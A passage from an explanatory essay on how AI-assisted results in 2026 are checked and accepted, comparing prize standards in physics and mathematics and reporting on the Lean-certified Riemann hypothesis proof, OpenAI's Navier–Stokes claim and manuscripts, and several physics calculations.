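| Supergravity, which adds supersymmetry to gravity (1976) | None | Special Breakthrough Prize, 2019 |

Roger Penrose's work on black holes was a theorem, so mathematicians could check it without observations. He still waited 55 years for his Nobel Prize, which he shared with two astronomers who had tracked stars orbiting the center of the Milky Way. Stephen Hawking used theories that physicists already trusted to show that black holes should emit radiation, and most physicists believe they do. But the radiation is far too faint to detect from any known black hole, and Hawking died in 2018 without a Nobel Prize.

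Past winners of the Breakthrough Prize choose new ones, so a theorist can win by persuading other leading physicists. The first winners in 2012 included Edward Witten, Nathan Seiberg and Nima Arkani-Hamed, largely for work that no experiment has confirmed. An AI system's result could count as a major discovery by this standard as soon as experts had checked and admired it, whereas the Nobel committee usually waits for experimental confirmation, which might take decades.

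The Breakthrough standard is reasonable for results about a theory, such as a short formula for a scattering amplitude, which is correct or incorrect regardless of experimental results. The standard is much less suitable for a claim that supergravity describes the world, because the judges' confidence in such a claim depends on the kind of non-empirical argument that Dawid defends and others dispute.

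### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians don't need observations, but they too disagree about when to accept a result. The status of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September is still uncertain. According to Hindustan Times, about 10,000 copies of the model worked for 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of continuous work in total. ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity.

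The prize rules allow the proof to include an outside force, but some mathematicians think that including one avoids the question most of them had in mind. The Clay Institute hasn't ruled on the proof, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the money. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reports that people have not verified the proof with as much confidence as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

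The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster posted about their progress hours before OpenAI's announcement. It also notes that their work built on a programme Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported the claim, nobody outside the mathematicians' team had checked it.

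On 6 October OpenAI released a little over 700 manuscripts by most counts, or 722 according to Hindustan Times. Mint reports that they offer solutions to at least 372 open problems. By the middle of the month OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised 14, or about 2 per cent of the total. That rate is low, but it covers only errors found in the first days, and Hindustan Times expects sorting through the manuscripts to take years. Some researchers have already built on the results. Others complain that they contain few surprising ideas, and more than two dozen Fields Medal winners have signed a statement criticising how AI companies approach mathematics.

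The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis states that all these other points lie on the line where the real part is ½. If so, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to a known estimate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean and a short note instead of a conventional paper.

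The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers compiled all 175,187 files and found no extra unproven assumptions, that several independently written programs accepted the proof, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error. The joint statement certifies the proof of the original hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims.

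The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore very likely valid, but nobody fully understands it. Alpöge admits that he doesn't follow all the arguments. By early December no journal had published a readable account, and the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize. According to MathWorld, the institute will consider a solution only after a qualifying publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so any award would come in late 2028 at the earliest.

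Some critics doubt that such a proof is mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares it to taking a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Others want a proof that people can follow from the start. Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof on the same day as Alpöge, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, finds the draft credible.

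### Comparing the records

The most prominent AI results of 2026 in the two fields had reached the following position by early December:

| Result | Importance before AI solved it | Checking so far | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The most famous open problem in mathematics | Outside groups certified the Lean proof in a day | Almost certainly proved, but poorly understood |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | A Millennium Prize problem | Lean accepts the code, but the paper doesn't fully match it | No ruling from the Clay Institute |
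| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Hundreds of open problems of varying importance | Incomplete | Mathematicians are still sorting them |
| Yang–Mills existence | Half of a Millennium Prize problem | A committee of five examined the theorem | Experts disagree about whether it solves that half |
| Nine-loop amplitude | A challenge within one specialty | Lance Dixon confirmed it in two weeks | Secure |
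| Gluon amplitudes | A puzzle known to specialists | The physicists who posed it checked the proof by hand | Other specialists have taken it up |

Mathematics is well ahead of physics in the importance of its results. The Riemann hypothesis was on David Hilbert's list of problems in 1900, while physicists proposed the nine-loop calculation as a benchmark only in June 2026. The one result about a physical theory with a comparable reputation, Yang–Mills existence, is itself a problem in mathematics. The gap may also reflect differences in companies' effort, since the nine-loop calculation cost a few thousand dollars and the Navier–Stokes proof reportedly cost millions.

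The fields also differ in how much work it takes to establish what a proof proves. The Riemann code is about 17 times as long as the Yang–Mills code, but length hardly mattered because a computer read the code. The Riemann checkers could compare the theorem with a definition that mathematicians had already agreed on, while the Yang–Mills committee had to devise its own tests, and experts still dispute the result.

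Physicists can be quicker than mathematicians to accept a calculation. By 2021, computers had confirmed that trillions of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, but mathematicians still wanted a proof. They have good reason to be strict. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured a limit on another quantity connected with the primes. The limit holds for every number anyone has tested, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it eventually fails. Physicists often settle for numerical agreement, as Parisi, Zamponi and their colleagues did when they relied on a + b = 1 for about a decade. For results of this kind, physics can be even easier to check than mathematics, provided that physicists accept a small risk of error.

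Experts have also badly misjudged the pace of progress. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Woit's doubts about Kaplan's forecast could be just as mistaken.

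But the surprises in mathematics are weak evidence about how soon AI will discover new laws of nature. The physics results in the table all follow from theories that physicists already had, so none of them needed an observation to confirm it. This supports dividing the subject as Fleming and colleagues do. An AI system may already have proposed the correct explanation of dark matter in one of thousands of generated papers, but physicists would have no way to pick it out without a measurement that favours it.
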